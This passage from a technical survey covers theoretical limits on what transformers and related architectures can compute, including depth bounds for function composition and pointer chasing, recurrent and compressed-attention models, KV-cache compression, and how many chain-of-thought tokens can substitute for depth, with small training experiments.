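For L = 2, the exponent in the theorem is 2^−8 = 1/256. The 32-head layer from the one-layer bound has Hdp = 32 · 128 · 16 = 2^16. The theorem therefore constrains a two-layer model of this size only on prompts of at least 2^(16·256) = 2^4096 tokens, a number with more than 1,200 digits. For three layers, the threshold rises to 2^65,536 tokens.

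The proof itself gives a somewhat better number. For L = 2, Chen and colleagues set K to (16Hdp)^8, which is 2^160 for this model, so the hard prompt has about K^14 = 2^2240 tokens. They chose K by a formula that works for every L. The two-function argument above only needs K to exceed 1,024 · Hdp, or 2^26, so a prompt of about 2^364 tokens is enough, which is still far more than any computer could store.

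The theorem constrains transformers very little at realistic prompt lengths. With a million tokens and two layers, it only implies that Hdp must be greater than about 1.06, which is true of every transformer. The one-layer bound, however, already applies to the same layer at about 10,670 facts.

The theorem guarantees only that a transformer that is too small gets at least one prompt wrong. It doesn't bound the share of prompts the model gets wrong, so it doesn't rule out a two-layer model that answers almost every such question correctly.

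The bound matters mainly for theory. For any fixed L, there is a task on which no slowly growing increase in width can make up for one missing layer. The exponent is probably tiny mostly because of the proof, which lets the players ask unlimited questions and uses the same wasteful formula for all depths. The real threshold could be much lower, but finding it would take experiments or a sharper argument.

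### Why the proof needs the causal mask

Because an encoder has no causal mask, the player with f_L could ask questions as well as answer them. That player holds more tokens than all the others combined, so the others could send it their entire inputs in one epoch. It would then know the answer and could pass it to the last player in the next epoch. Two epochs would therefore be enough for any L, and the communication model would no longer give a useful bound.

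A different proof for encoders would face a well-known obstacle. Michael Hahn suggested in 2020 that such a proof would imply a breakthrough about circuits, and Chen and colleagues worked out the argument in detail. Their argument uses symmetric circuits, in which each gate's output depends only on how many of its inputs are 1. They showed that an encoder with 6L layers and size on the order of (S/N)² can simulate any symmetric circuit with L layers and S wires.

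To simulate a gate, the encoder first counts how many of the gate's inputs are 1. If the gate has few inputs, one position can collect them all, with a separate head for each. If it has many, several positions each count some of the inputs, and another head averages the counts. The number of positions is known, so the average gives the total. The remaining layers then look up the gate's output for that total.

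If someone proved that an 18-layer encoder needs size N^ε for some problem, then a three-layer symmetric circuit with S wires could solve that problem only if (S/N)² were at least about N^ε, which means S would be at least on the order of N^(1+ε/2). With ε = 0.1, that is N^1.05 wires. When Chen and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody had a nontrivial lower bound even against three-layer symmetric circuits with on the order of N wires, so this bound would have been new.

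Existing circuit lower bounds don't help with encoders either. A threshold circuit can simulate an encoder, but simulating a single attention layer takes at least on the order of N² wires, and the best known lower bounds for such circuits are only slightly above N.

The link to circuits assumes that an encoder can use different parameters at different positions. If all positions must share parameters, a lower bound for encoders follows from a standard theorem about running time, because a small network can't store enough information to solve every problem. Chen and colleagues consider such a bound uninteresting because we learn nothing specific about transformers from it. Their bound for decoder-only transformers also holds when the parameters vary from position to position.

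### Later work on the bound

Researchers have since applied the communication model to other problems, but have not improved the exponent. Arunachalam and colleagues used it in August 2026 to compare transformers with quantum circuits. They describe sequential function composition as an iterated index problem, in which each number read from a list determines where to read in the next list. They constructed a variant that can be solved by a quantum circuit with depth on the order of log log N followed by a single AND gate. To solve the same variant, a decoder-only transformer with a fixed number of layers needs a size that grows as a fixed power of N.

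The variant has to repeat its input many times because a quantum circuit can't freely copy data. If the copies disagree, the correct output is 0. For two functions, the construction uses K^24 copies, which increases the prompt from about K^14 tokens to about K^38, so the bound is weaker than the original. Arunachalam and colleagues list stronger bounds as an open problem. They think someone could conceivably prove that the size must grow in proportion to N without first solving a major problem in complexity theory. They also ask whether a similar separation holds when the answer only has to be right with probability 2/3.

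Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, extended the model to transformers that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, a cheaper kind that summarizes the earlier tokens in a fixed amount of memory. They added messages that travel along the line of players, each passing a short summary to the next. Their theorem covers transformers with L − 1 ordinary attention layers, each followed by 2^(3L²) linear ones. For L = 2, that is one ordinary layer and 4,096 linear layers. Such a transformer still can't compose L functions if

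Hdp ≤ N^(2^(−4L−2)).

The exponent for L = 2 is 1/1,024, so the bound applies only to prompts even longer than in the original. Ye and colleagues describe the task as theoretical and caution that its practical implications need testing.

Much larger exponents are possible for models with less attention. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Eitan, Yehudai and Maron, 2026) studies blocks with one full-attention layer and several recurrent layers, which read the input one token at a time and keep a fixed-size memory. It proves that composing two n-entry functions requires a size on the order of √n when the tables come first and the query comes last. The proof uses a different game, in which each player sees every input except their own.

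For models with no attention layers, the requirement can be nearly as large as the input. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves this for state-space models, a type of recurrent network. An L-layer model can compose L + 3 functions with an error of at most 1/3 only if d²p is at least on the order of N/L³. Here d²p is roughly the number of bits in a summary of the model's effect on a stretch of input. Two players can run the model by exchanging such summaries, so the proof can use the pointer-chasing bound of Mao and colleagues directly.

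## Recurrent models, cheaper attention and compressed caches

Pointer doubling works because every position can look up a different earlier position in the same layer. Ordinary attention does this by making on the order of N² comparisons per layer and storing a key and value for each of the N tokens. Recurrent networks and many more efficient forms of attention avoid this by compressing the earlier tokens into a summary of limited size. Sanford and colleagues proved that such models lose the advantage of pointer doubling and need k layers for k hops, unless the summary has at least on the order of N/k⁶ bits.

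### Players who speak in the wrong order

The proof uses pointer chasing with k players instead of two. Player 1 holds the table for the first step, Player 2 the table for the second, and so on. Each table has n entries with distinct targets. All players know the starting entry and must determine which half of the final column the walk ends in. In each round, every player sends one message to all the others. Player k speaks first and Player 1 last, which is the worst possible order.

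In the first round, only Player 1 knows anything about the walk, and Player 1 speaks last. Player 2 therefore announces the next entry in the second round, Player 3 in the third, and the walk ends in round k. Each message has only about log n bits. If Player 1 spoke first, a single round would be enough. The players can also save a round if Player k lists which half each of the n entries in the last table leads to, but this takes n bits.

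Assadi and N (2021), in *Graph Streaming Lower Bounds for Parameter Estimation and Property Testing*, proved that players with fewer than k rounds need messages of at least order n/k⁵ bits to answer correctly with probability 2/3. The result builds on earlier work by Sudipto Guha and Andrew McGregor on streaming algorithms, which read a long list several times with little memory. If the list gives the tables from last to first, each reading extends the known path by only one step. Earlier proofs relied on tables with independent random entries, and Assadi and N adapted them to perfect matchings, which the k-hop encoding needs.

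### One sweep for each layer

The k-hop string also lists the tables from last to first. We can cut it into k segments with one table each, and give the first segment to Player k and the last, with the starting token, to Player 1. Each table then has n ≈ N/(2k) entries, so a bound of order n/k⁵ becomes one of order N/k⁶.

The players can run one layer of a recurrent network in a single round, because each position passes only a hidden state to the next. Player k processes the first segment and shares the final hidden state with everyone. Player k − 1 continues from that state, and so on down to Player 1. Afterwards, every player knows the layer's outputs for their own segment, which is all they need to start the next layer. A network with L layers therefore takes L rounds, with messages as long as its hidden state.

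A recurrent network that solves the k-hop task therefore needs at least k layers or a hidden state of order N/k⁶ bits. The bound holds for any state-update function, so it also covers state-space models such as Mamba. It doesn't cover ordinary attention, because the players, like Alice and Bob, would need too much communication to simulate it.

The order of the tokens matters here. If the starting entry came first and the tables followed in their natural order, a single recurrent layer could follow the whole chain by remembering only the current entry.

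### Kernel attention and sliding windows

Kernel-based attention, as in the Performer, replaces each exponential weight with the inner product of two lists of m′ features, one for the query and one for the key. The layer can then multiply each key's features by the corresponding value and sum the results over all positions into one m′ × m table. It multiplies every query's features by this same table, so the running time grows with N instead of N².

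The table is also short enough to send as a message. Each player adds up the contributions of their own tokens and announces the result, which takes about mm′Hp bits for H heads. The players then add up the tables and compute the layer's output for their own tokens. A kernel-based transformer therefore needs at least k layers unless mm′Hp is at least of order N/k⁶. If it has fewer layers, and k and the other dimensions grow only like a very small power of N, then m′ has to be nearly as large as N, and the running time is close to N² again.

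The Longformer saves time by restricting which tokens a position can read. Each position sees w neighbours on either side, plus every g-th token of the input. To simulate a layer, the players only have to share the tokens near the edges of their segments and the ones that everyone can read. The result is at least k layers unless

(w + N/(gk)) · mHp is at least of order N/k⁶.

Sanford and colleagues write N/k² on the right-hand side in their main text, but their proof gives N/k⁶. They also use the k-player game to prove limits on one-layer transformers that write reasoning tokens.

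### How large the bounds are

For an input of a million tokens, N/k⁶ is small even for short chains:

| Hops | N/k⁶, in bits |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15,625 |
| 4 | 244 |
| 7 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1 |

These values leave out an unknown constant factor, but no plausible constant would make them matter for real models. Ye and colleagues show that a linear-attention head of dimension d works like a recurrent layer whose state has d² + d numbers. For the 32-head layer from the earlier sections, the state has about 8.5 million bits, and with four hops, N/k⁶ reaches that size only at about 35 billion tokens.

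The sixth power is probably an artifact of the proof. With ten hops and a million tokens, each table has 50,000 entries. The protocol in which Player k describes the whole last table therefore uses messages of 50,000 bits, while the lower bound guarantees only about one bit. For two players, the bound of Mao and colleagues loses only a factor of k. The previous section's bound of order N/L³ for state-space models builds on that result. With seven layers, ten functions and a million tokens, it requires a state of about 2,900 bits, which is much more than one bit but still far smaller than a real state.

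The bounds show how recurrent models scale, but they don't explain why a particular one fails on long inputs. *Weighted State Souping for Efficient Long-Context Retrieval* (Tong, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Mamba-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters got worse at multi-hop questions as the number of irrelevant documents grew. A simpler explanation may be that the model loses early facts if its state fades quickly and accumulates irrelevant material if it fades slowly.

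Their remedy is to encode each document separately and then combine the resulting states, using weights that depend on the question. Accuracy stayed nearly constant with several times as many documents as in training. However, the model can no longer combine facts from different documents before it processes the question. Tong and colleagues' construction for this design uses one layer per hop.

A model that reads the documents in sequence can sometimes do better. Tong and colleagues built a recurrent model that follows 2^L hops with L + 1 layers if the input lists each chain in one piece and in forward order. The last layer stores only where each chain starts and ends. For 100 chains of 16 hops with 10,000 possible labels, storing this takes about 1,300 bits instead of 21,000. The result is consistent with the k-layer bound because the k-hop task uses the opposite order and every entry of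 its first table may begin a different chain.

### Looking up only the closest matches

In doubling, a position that has stored a pointer only has to find the one key that matches, so it doesn't need to compare itself with every other position. In *Fast attention mechanisms*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used this to design a form of attention that needs less compute but keeps the doubling shortcut. They call it approximate nearest-neighbour attention (ANNA) because each query reads only from keys close to it.

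The method relies on hash functions that usually assign nearby vectors to the same bucket:

1. For each key, the layer computes a bucket number, adds the value to that bucket's total and increases its count by one.
2. For each query, it computes a bucket number in the same way and reads the total and the count.
3. It repeats this with several independent hash tables and divides the sum of the totals by the sum of the counts.

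The running time grows roughly like N^(1 + 3/c²), where a key may be up to c times as far away as a true neighbour and still receive weight. With c = 10, the exponent is 1.03.

Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer with this kind of attention can solve the k-hop task with on the order of log k layers and a width of any fixed positive power of N. Ordinary attention needs only constant width, partly because its first lookup is easier. Many earlier positions may contain the same letter, and averaging over all exact matches doesn't pick out the most recent one. Liu and colleagues instead translate a parallel algorithm for the MPC model into layers, which requires more width and more layers per step.

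They also proved that ANNA can simulate kernel-based attention with only a constant factor more layers. Kernel-based attention with small tables of sums cannot simulate ANNA with so few extra layers, because it needs k layers for the k-hop task.

It is less clear whether networks can learn to use this. The hashing procedure isn't differentiable, so Liu and colleagues trained ordinary attention and then replaced it with hashing. They tested only one hop, on strings of 100 tokens over four letters. The best two-layer network had an error rate of about 10%, even with more than 32 hash tables in at least one layer.

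Attention that saves compute by selecting whole blocks of tokens may be less suited to exact lookups. Ye and colleagues studied the task of deciding, for each number in a list of N, whether it and an earlier number sum to a multiple of M. A single layer that compresses blocks of B tokens and then reads a few of them in full needs size of order B log N. One ordinary attention head with embedding dimension 3 can solve the task, and ANNA can solve a nearly identical one with a single head of embedding dimension 1.

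### Hybrid models that follow several links

Many recent language models mix the two approaches. Kimi K3, Nemotron 3 Ultra and OLMo Hybrid, for example, use blocks with one full-attention layer and several layers that need less compute. The full-attention layer caches all keys and values, but the other layers usually can't read this cache. As the previous section described, such a block needs size of order √n to compose two functions with n entries each. Eitan and colleagues showed that this remains true even if the other layers can read the few cache entries that get the most attention from the current token, since these may not include the entries needed for the second lookup.

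Their alternative, Multi-hop Retrieval Attention (MuRA), also follows the attention links of the tokens it finds. It lists the tokens that the current token attends to most, adds the tokens that those attend to most, and continues for m hops. The later layers can then read all the listed tokens from the cache.

Eitan and colleagues proved that one such block can compose m functions, even if it follows only one link from each token. In the proof, each table entry attends most to the entry it points to in the next table, and the final token attends most to the entry it names. Following m links from the final token therefore collects exactly the chain. A second layer averages these m + 1 tokens. Only the chain's last token carries a nonzero value, so multiplying the average by m + 1 gives the answer. The block needs one head, a width proportional to m and numbers with on the order of log N bits.

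This doesn't contradict the lower bounds on depth, because the block follows the chain outside its layers. The attention layer computes all the links at once, and an ordinary program then steps through a list of position numbers. That still takes m steps, but each step takes much less computation than a layer.

A block that follows only m links needs a size of at least order n^(1/(m+1)) to compose m + 1 functions. For three links and a million entries, that is only about 32. The older √n bound isn't restrictive for large models either. By this measure, a block with width 4,096, 16-bit numbers and four recurrent layers after the attention layer has a size of about 330,000, so the bound restricts the block only for tables with more than 100 billion entries.

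The measured differences were nevertheless large in very small models. Eitan and colleagues trained single blocks of width 16 on sequences of five random tables with 25 to 30 entries each. Every block had one full-attention layer and four cheaper ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs:

| Type of cheaper layer | 1 function | 2 functions | 3 functions | 4 functions |
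|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuRA, 1 hop | 83.1 | 44.5 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| MuRA, 2 hops | 100.0 | 99.3 | 30.3 | 3.7 |
| MuRA, 3 hops | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 27.8 |
| MuRA, 4 hops | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Linear attention | 100.0 | 57.8 | 15.0 | 8.8 |
| Sliding window of 32 tokens | 100.0 | 85.2 | 59.9 | 3.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet (recurrent) | 82.1 | 25.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 |

Random guessing would give about 3.6%. All the MuRA versions could read about the same number of tokens, so their results differed because of the number of hops. But the training was unusually helpful, since it supplied the correct answer for every intermediate number of functions at every token. The experiment also used only one block, whereas real hybrid models stack many and can do further lookups in later attention layers.

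### Compressed caches

When a model with full attention generates text, it has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. For a model with 32 of the 32-head layers described above, this cache takes half a megabyte per token, or 52 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. Many systems therefore delete the entries of tokens that seem unimportant.

Wang (2026) proved in *How Much Cache Does Reasoning Need?* that a transformer needs at least (k − 1)/s layers for k hops if all positions in a layer can read only the same s tokens. The proof counts how many tokens can influence the answer. Each layer makes at most s new tokens available, and these tokens have themselves read only from the caches of earlier layers. After L layers, the final position therefore depends on at most Ls tokens besides itself. The answer depends on k table entries, so 1 + Ls must be at least k.

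This is a weak limit, since it allows a single layer to follow 1,000 pointers with 1,000 cached tokens. Wang conjectures that the depth must be at least of order

⌈k/s⌉ · ⌈log n/(Hmp)⌉,

where m is the number of values per head. The proof is missing one step. Even if the conjecture is true, the second factor matters only for tiny models, because Hmp is 65,536 for the 32-head layer and the factor rounds up to 1.

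However, Wang's assumptions imply a much stronger limit than k/s. The rule that chooses the cache may only use tokens that an earlier layer has already read. Otherwise, it could follow the chain itself and cache just the last pointer. This means the rule can't use a pointer's destination until a layer has read that pointer. In the worst case, the next entry always lies outside everything cached so far, so each layer adds at most one hop. The transformer then needs k layers, as long as the caches of all layers together cover less than about half the table. Wang also describes a doubling method that needs only about (k/s) log s layers, but it breaks the rule's restriction because it would have to cache a stretch of the chain before reading the pointers that lead there.

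For a table of 100,000 entries and 1,000 cached tokens per layer, this means 32 layers can reliably follow at most 32 pointers. If each layer keeps a tenth of the entries, five layers cover half the table, so the argument never requires more than about five layers. The argument also doesn't apply to systems that process the whole prompt with full attention and delete entries only afterwards, because the positions may have combined their pointers before the deletion.

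Wang also calculated the probability that a cache contains every entry needed for T lookups. If the system chooses its caches at random, the probability is about (s/n)^T for large tables. If it follows the chain, only the first entry has to be cached by chance, so the probability is s/n. With a tenth of the entries cached and three lookups, the probabilities are 0.1% and 10%. This may help explain why deleting the tokens that receive the least attention works better than deleting tokens at random.

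Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, tested compression on Llama and Qwen models. In one of their seven sets of synthetic passages, a subject is linked to three other entities, and the questions follow the chain. Across the tasks, moderate compression reduced accuracy little but noticeably degraded the models' internal representations. Near 90% compression, every model began to make up answers much more often. This coincided with a sharp rise in how often tokens needed for the answer were missing from every head's cache. Some answers failed even though the tokens were still there, because the heads had all come to attend to the same places.

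Accuracy can depend on what a system deletes from its cache and when, as well as on how much it deletes. *StepKV* (2026) studies agents that answer multi-hop questions in several reasoning steps, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its method deletes from the cache only after a step is complete, and takes the importance of whole steps into account. With small caches, it preserved accuracy much better than methods that delete individual tokens in the middle of a step.

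With a compressed cache, a model can reach the right final answer through a derivation that relies on unsupported evidence. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) found such cases when it tested eleven compression methods by replaying reasoning that the uncompressed model had written. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) found that attention-based deletion worked well for reasoning models and sometimes beat the full cache. With small caches, however, some methods led the models to write more tokens, which offsets part of the saving from compression.

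## How many written reasoning steps replace depth

A one-layer transformer can follow any number of pointers if it writes down each result before looking up the next, which takes about one token per pointer. Following 1,024 pointers takes either about 12 layers in a single pass or about 1,024 written tokens from a one-layer model. With a simplified kind of attention, a single layer provably can't do it with fewer tokens. Little is known about how much a model with several layers can shorten its chain of thought.

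### One token per pointer

Suppose the prompt lists a pointer table as f(1), f(2), …, f(n), so that the token at position i is f(i), and the walk starts at entry 1. One attention head is enough:

1. The head reads position 1, and the model writes f(1).
2. The new token is now the last one in the sequence. Its query matches the position that it names, so the head reads f(f(1)), and the model writes that.
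3. The model repeats step 2 until it has written k tokens. The last one is the answer.

With the table 3, 1, 4, 2, the model writes 3, 4, 2 and 1. Every step applies the same weights to the same kind of lookup, so a longer chain needs no extra layers or width. The model only has to stop at the right step, and it can get the number of steps taken from the position of its last token.

The k-hop task needs slightly more, because the model has to write the position where each hop landed instead of the letter there. In the string "baebcabebdea", it first writes 7. The first two layers of the doubling construction already store every position's first hop. In a third layer, the model can use the written token "7" to look up the pointer stored at position 7, which points to position 5, where the answer c is. Three layers of constant width can therefore do one hop per written token. This assumes that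 the vocabulary has a token for every position. With an ordinary vocabulary, a large position number takes several tokens.

### Limits for one layer of ordinary attention

Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer needs at least k reasoning tokens for the k-hop task, unless its size mHp is at least on the order of N/k⁶. The proof uses the same k-player game as the bound for recurrent networks. All players know the tokens written so far, so they can work out the next one by sending about mHp bits each. Each written token therefore takes about one round of the game, as does each layer of a recurrent network. Like the proofs of the other one-layer bounds, this one fails when the transformer has a second layer.

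Peng and colleagues used the two-party problem instead. Alice and Bob each hold half of a function's table, and the transformer has to apply the function many times in a row. For each written token, both players send their share of the heads' outputs, H(d + 1)p bits each. R tokens therefore take 2R rounds. If R were much smaller than the number of pointers, this would break the known lower bounds. The theorem states that a single layer needs at least on the order of

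√(n/(Hdp))

written steps for some number of repetitions. The proof uses chains of up to a hundredth of this length.

Neither bound applies to 1,024 pointers at any realistic input length. For the 32-head layer from the earlier sections, Hdp is 65,536, so the proof by Peng and colleagues needs a table of about 7 × 10^14 entries to cover a chain of 1,024. The bound by Sanford and colleagues needs an input of about 2^76 tokens, even if the unknown constant is 1, because k⁶ alone is 2^60.

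### Hard attention and the rank of a function

A much sharper result holds for hard attention, a simplified model in which each head reads only the highest-scoring position instead of averaging over many. *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* proves that the number of tokens a one-layer, one-head transformer of this kind must write, including the answer, equals the rank of the function it computes, whatever the network's width or precision.

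Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler introduced the rank in 1989 to study how computers can learn decision trees. It can be defined by a guessing game in which a solver who can't see the input asks questions of the form "is the symbol at position i equal to s?". Only "yes" answers count, and the rank is the number of them that the best strategy needs on the worst input.

In pointer chasing, the solver can ask whether f(1) is 1, then whether it is 2, and so on until the answer is yes. It then does the same for f(f(1)). Following t pointers adds t points, so the rank is at most t.

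A hard-attention head carries out one round of this game. Its score for a position depends only on the position, the symbol there and the last written token. The last token therefore fixes a ranking of all position-symbol pairs, and the head reads the highest-ranked pair that occurs in the input. This is equivalent to going through a list of yes-or-no questions and stopping at the first yes. Conversely, a transformer can carry out any strategy by writing a token for the solver's current state. This may need an enormous vocabulary, because a strategy can have a huge number of states, but for pointers the model only has to write the current entry.

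To prove that t − 1 points are not enough, let an opponent make up the table while answering:

1. The opponent says yes to "is f(i) equal to j?" only if f(i) is still open, j is not 1, and no earlier yes has used j as a target.
2. After t − 1 such answers, at most t − 1 entries are fixed. They all have different targets, and none of them points back to 1.
3. The opponent now sends every other entry to a single unused value y, including y itself.
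4. The walk from 1 can't get caught in a loop of fixed entries, because only one fixed entry leads to each target and none leads to 1. It must therefore reach y within t steps, and it stays there.

If the table has more than 2t entries, the opponent can always choose a y that differs from the solver's answer. So for 1,024 pointers, a one-head model of any width must write exactly 1,024 tokens if the table has more than 2,048 entries.

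With H heads, the model can run through H lists of questions at once. For some functions this may reduce the number of steps by a factor of up to H, but it doesn't help with long pointer tables. Alice and Bob can again simulate the model, with each player reporting the best match in their half of the table for each list. They alternate who reports first, so a player can combine the last message of one step with the first message of the next, and r steps take r + 1 rounds instead of 2r. A model that used fewer than t steps would therefore let them follow t pointers in t rounds with Bob speaking first, which requires exchanging on the order of n bits. Given Viola's bound of n/8 bits, 32 heads can't save even one step out of 1,024 once the table has more than about 55 million entries.

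### Several layers and a chain of thought

Real models have many layers, so they can combine doubling with writing. In the k-hop construction, a written token that names a position can read a one-hop pointer there in layer 3. It can then read a two-hop pointer at the new position in layer 4, a four-hop pointer in layer 5, and so on. With L layers, each written token after the first can therefore advance the walk by up to 2^(L−2) − 1 hops. It can also skip some of these reads, so k doesn't have to be a power of two. For 1,024 hops, the numbers are as follows:

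| Layers | Tokens written, including the answer | Layers run one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,023 | 3,069 |
| 4 | 341 | 1,364 |
| 7 | 33 | 231 |
| 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 |

The single pass is much faster if enough hardware is available, but it does more work in total. On a prompt of a million tokens, 12 layers with one head each perform 12 million lookups. A three-layer model performs 3 million lookups for the prompt and about 3,000 more for its written tokens.

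Nobody has shown that this trade-off is optimal. Sanford and colleagues left open what chains of thought can do at depths above one. *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*, in the version published in June 2026, still describes the extension to several layers or to ordinary attention as a challenge for future work. Circuit complexity gives a weaker limit. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it writes only on the order of log N tokens. If TC⁰ doesn't contain all of L, a fixed-depth transformer must write more than that to solve the k-hop task when k grows like √N. The best known method uses about √N tokens at any fixed depth, so the gap between the two bounds is very large.

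*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves unconditionally that, for hard-attention transformers of any fixed depth, the length of the chain must grow at least in proportion to the input for several tasks, including parity (whether a string of N bits contains an even or odd number of 1s). The proof fixes some of the input bits so that they draw the attention of every head. Each number inside the network then depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Fixing those few bits for every written token determines the whole chain and the answer. If the chain is much shorter than the input, many bits are still free, and flipping any one of them changes the parity but not the transformer's answer.

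This method gives little information about short pointer chains, because fixing the k entries on the path determines the answer, but it does apply to very long ones. The parity of N bits can be written as a pointer problem with two entries for each bit, "even so far" and "odd so far". Each entry points to an entry for the next bit, of the same kind if the current bit is 0 and of the other kind if it is 1. Computing parity then means following N pointers among about 2N entries, so a model with a fixed number of hard-attention layers needs on the order of N written tokens to follow such a chain. The table above is consistent with this, since L layers shorten the chain only by a constant factor.

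It is unclear how far such bounds carry over to real attention. An ordinary attention head can measure the fraction of 1s in a string by averaging, and some constructions use this to compute parity without writing any reasoning steps. But transformers struggle to learn parity on long inputs. Amiri and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 500 bits, with chains that included only every second or third running parity, or fewer. The models succeeded only when the chain skipped at most about two values at a time.

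Chen and colleagues use their depth bound to prove that writing out steps helps ordinary attention on one task. The task composes L functions, with some of the arguments given only at the end of the prompt. A single layer with a chain of thought can solve it at a size that grows like a power of log N, while L layers without a chain need a size that grows like a fixed power of N. The single layer first writes the starting value together with the arguments. It then does one lookup per token and copies the arguments each time, because its next query can depend only on the last token. We can't infer anything about prompts of realistic length from this separation or from the depth bound.

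### What can cross a cut in the prompt

In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) study the length of reasoning with a more abstract model, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). It cuts the input at an arbitrary point and limits what can pass from the first part to the second. An *a*-bit summary of the first part can cross the cut, but it can't depend on the second part. Attention from the second part can also pick out *b* tokens from the first. A task counts as easy if fixed values of *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of every length and every cut. A chain of thought breaks a harder task into easy steps, one for each written token.

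Pointer chasing needs almost no bandwidth if the model writes each pointer. With a = 0 and b = 1, k written tokens are enough to follow k pointers. The last written token identifies the next entry, which is either already in the second part or is the one token that crosses the cut. Tomlinson and colleagues show that, without writing, a version of the model with ℓ layers and fixed bandwidth can't follow k pointers through a long table once k is slightly more than 2ℓb, provided k grows more slowly than the table. They don't prove that k written tokens are necessary.

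This hardness result doesn't carry over to real transformers, because attention in a BAPO can retrieve only the original tokens. With 12 layers and b = 1, the theorem rules out following chains of about 30 pointers. The proof covers chains that only move left, but a small 12-layer transformer can follow 1,024 pointers in such chains by doubling, which uses intermediate results that the BAPO model leaves out.

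The paper's lower bounds on reasoning length concern three other tasks:

- deciding whether a list of bits contains more 1s than 0s
- finding two numbers in a list that, together with the last one, sum to a multiple of a given number
- deciding whether a path connects two nodes in a graph

For all three, the number of written tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input. Pointer chasing needs fewer because the number depends on the hops instead of the length of the table. A chain of 1,000 pointers in a table of a million entries takes 1,000 tokens.

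Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on these three tasks, but not on pointer chasing. They used 500 examples of each problem size, from 5 to 101. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning at any level, its accuracy was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the problem size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest examples of the first two tasks, but its accuracy on the first still fell to about 75%.

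The theory doesn't fully explain these counts. When the researchers turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to reason in exactly 200 words, it remained nearly perfect on the largest number-matching and graph problems, but it did worse with 50 or 100 words. The path problem is the closest of the three to pointer chasing, but its graphs contained many extra edges that could create shortcuts, so the results don't show how many tokens the model uses per hop.

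### When a model can do without its chain

A model that has learned to write a chain of thought may not need what it writes. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, define a task's ceiling as the highest accuracy that circuits in TC⁰ can reach on it. A transformer with a fixed number of layers, run a fixed number of times, can't exceed this ceiling however it was trained. Three theorems follow:

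- If someone replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler, accuracy falls to the ceiling or below.
- If a shallow circuit could write chains similar to the model's own, the model's accuracy could exceed the ceiling only by as much as the two kinds of chain differ.
- Once the chain is finished, a shallow circuit can read the answer from the chain and the question at least as accurately as the model does.

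A deep enough transformer can follow any fixed number of pointers in one pass, so the maximum accuracy without a chain of thought is 100%. The theorems therefore don't imply that following 1,024 pointers ever requires a chain of thought. They matter when the number of hops grows with the input, and even then the maximum accuracy on typical inputs is usually unknown.

He and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on products of permutations. The model is given n elements of a group and has to multiply them. In the hardest case, the group is the 60 even permutations of five objects, so the input is effectively n pointer tables in sequence, with five entries each. The accuracy ceiling for this group is 1 in 60, the same as random guessing. For transformers whose numbers have on the order of log N bits, this ceiling depends on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ doesn't contain NC¹, because otherwise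 a TC⁰ circuit could solve the task exactly.

Small transformers that wrote every intermediate product solved problems of every length up to 128. Replacing the chain with filler, random tokens or a template reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models that had to answer without a chain could track about 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, even though training gave them the correct product at every position.

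Models that wrote shorter chains, with only every second product or fewer, did no better than guessing. This probably reflects a failure of training more than a limit of the architecture, since four-layer models could combine about 30 elements without writing anything.

The results for larger models are harder to interpret. With its full chain, Qwen3-32B correctly answered 62% of problems with four elements and 29% of those with eight. When filler replaced the chain, no Qwen3 model from 4 to 32 billion parameters scored above 3%. But the models did equally badly without a chain on groups whose ceiling is 100%, so the ceiling can't explain those scores.

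The same caution applies to mathematics benchmarks. Replacing the chain of thought with filler reduced the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, and that of Qwen3-32B by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its tokens lowered it about as much as removing the chain. These models clearly depended on what they had written, but the experiments don't show whether a model of the same depth could have learned to answer without writing out its reasoning.

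## What transformers learn when trained on multi-hop tasks

Small transformers can learn something close to pointer doubling from examples of the k-hop task, at least when their training data mixes short chains with long ones. When the facts are stored in the weights instead of the prompt, the models researchers have trained look up one hop at a time and need far more training data for each extra hop.

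### The first k-hop experiments

Sanford and colleagues trained small decoder-only transformers with two to six layers to follow chains of up to 16 hops. The first of each input's 100 tokens gave the number of hops, drawn at random from 0 to 16 (with zero hops, the answer is the letter itself). The other 99 formed a random string over four letters in which no letter followed itself, so a chain couldn't get stuck at a doubled letter. Each hop moves three positions to the left on average, so a 16-hop chain reaches back about 48 positions.

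The networks had to give the k-hop answer at every position, and the error rates count only positions where the chain doesn't run out. Each network saw 3.2 million fresh strings during training. With a width of 128 and four heads per layer, the results closely followed the doubling pattern:

| Layers | Parameters | Longest chain learned with small error | Longest chain at one hop per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
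| 2 | 413,440 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 611,712 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 809,984 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1,008,256 | 8 | 4 |
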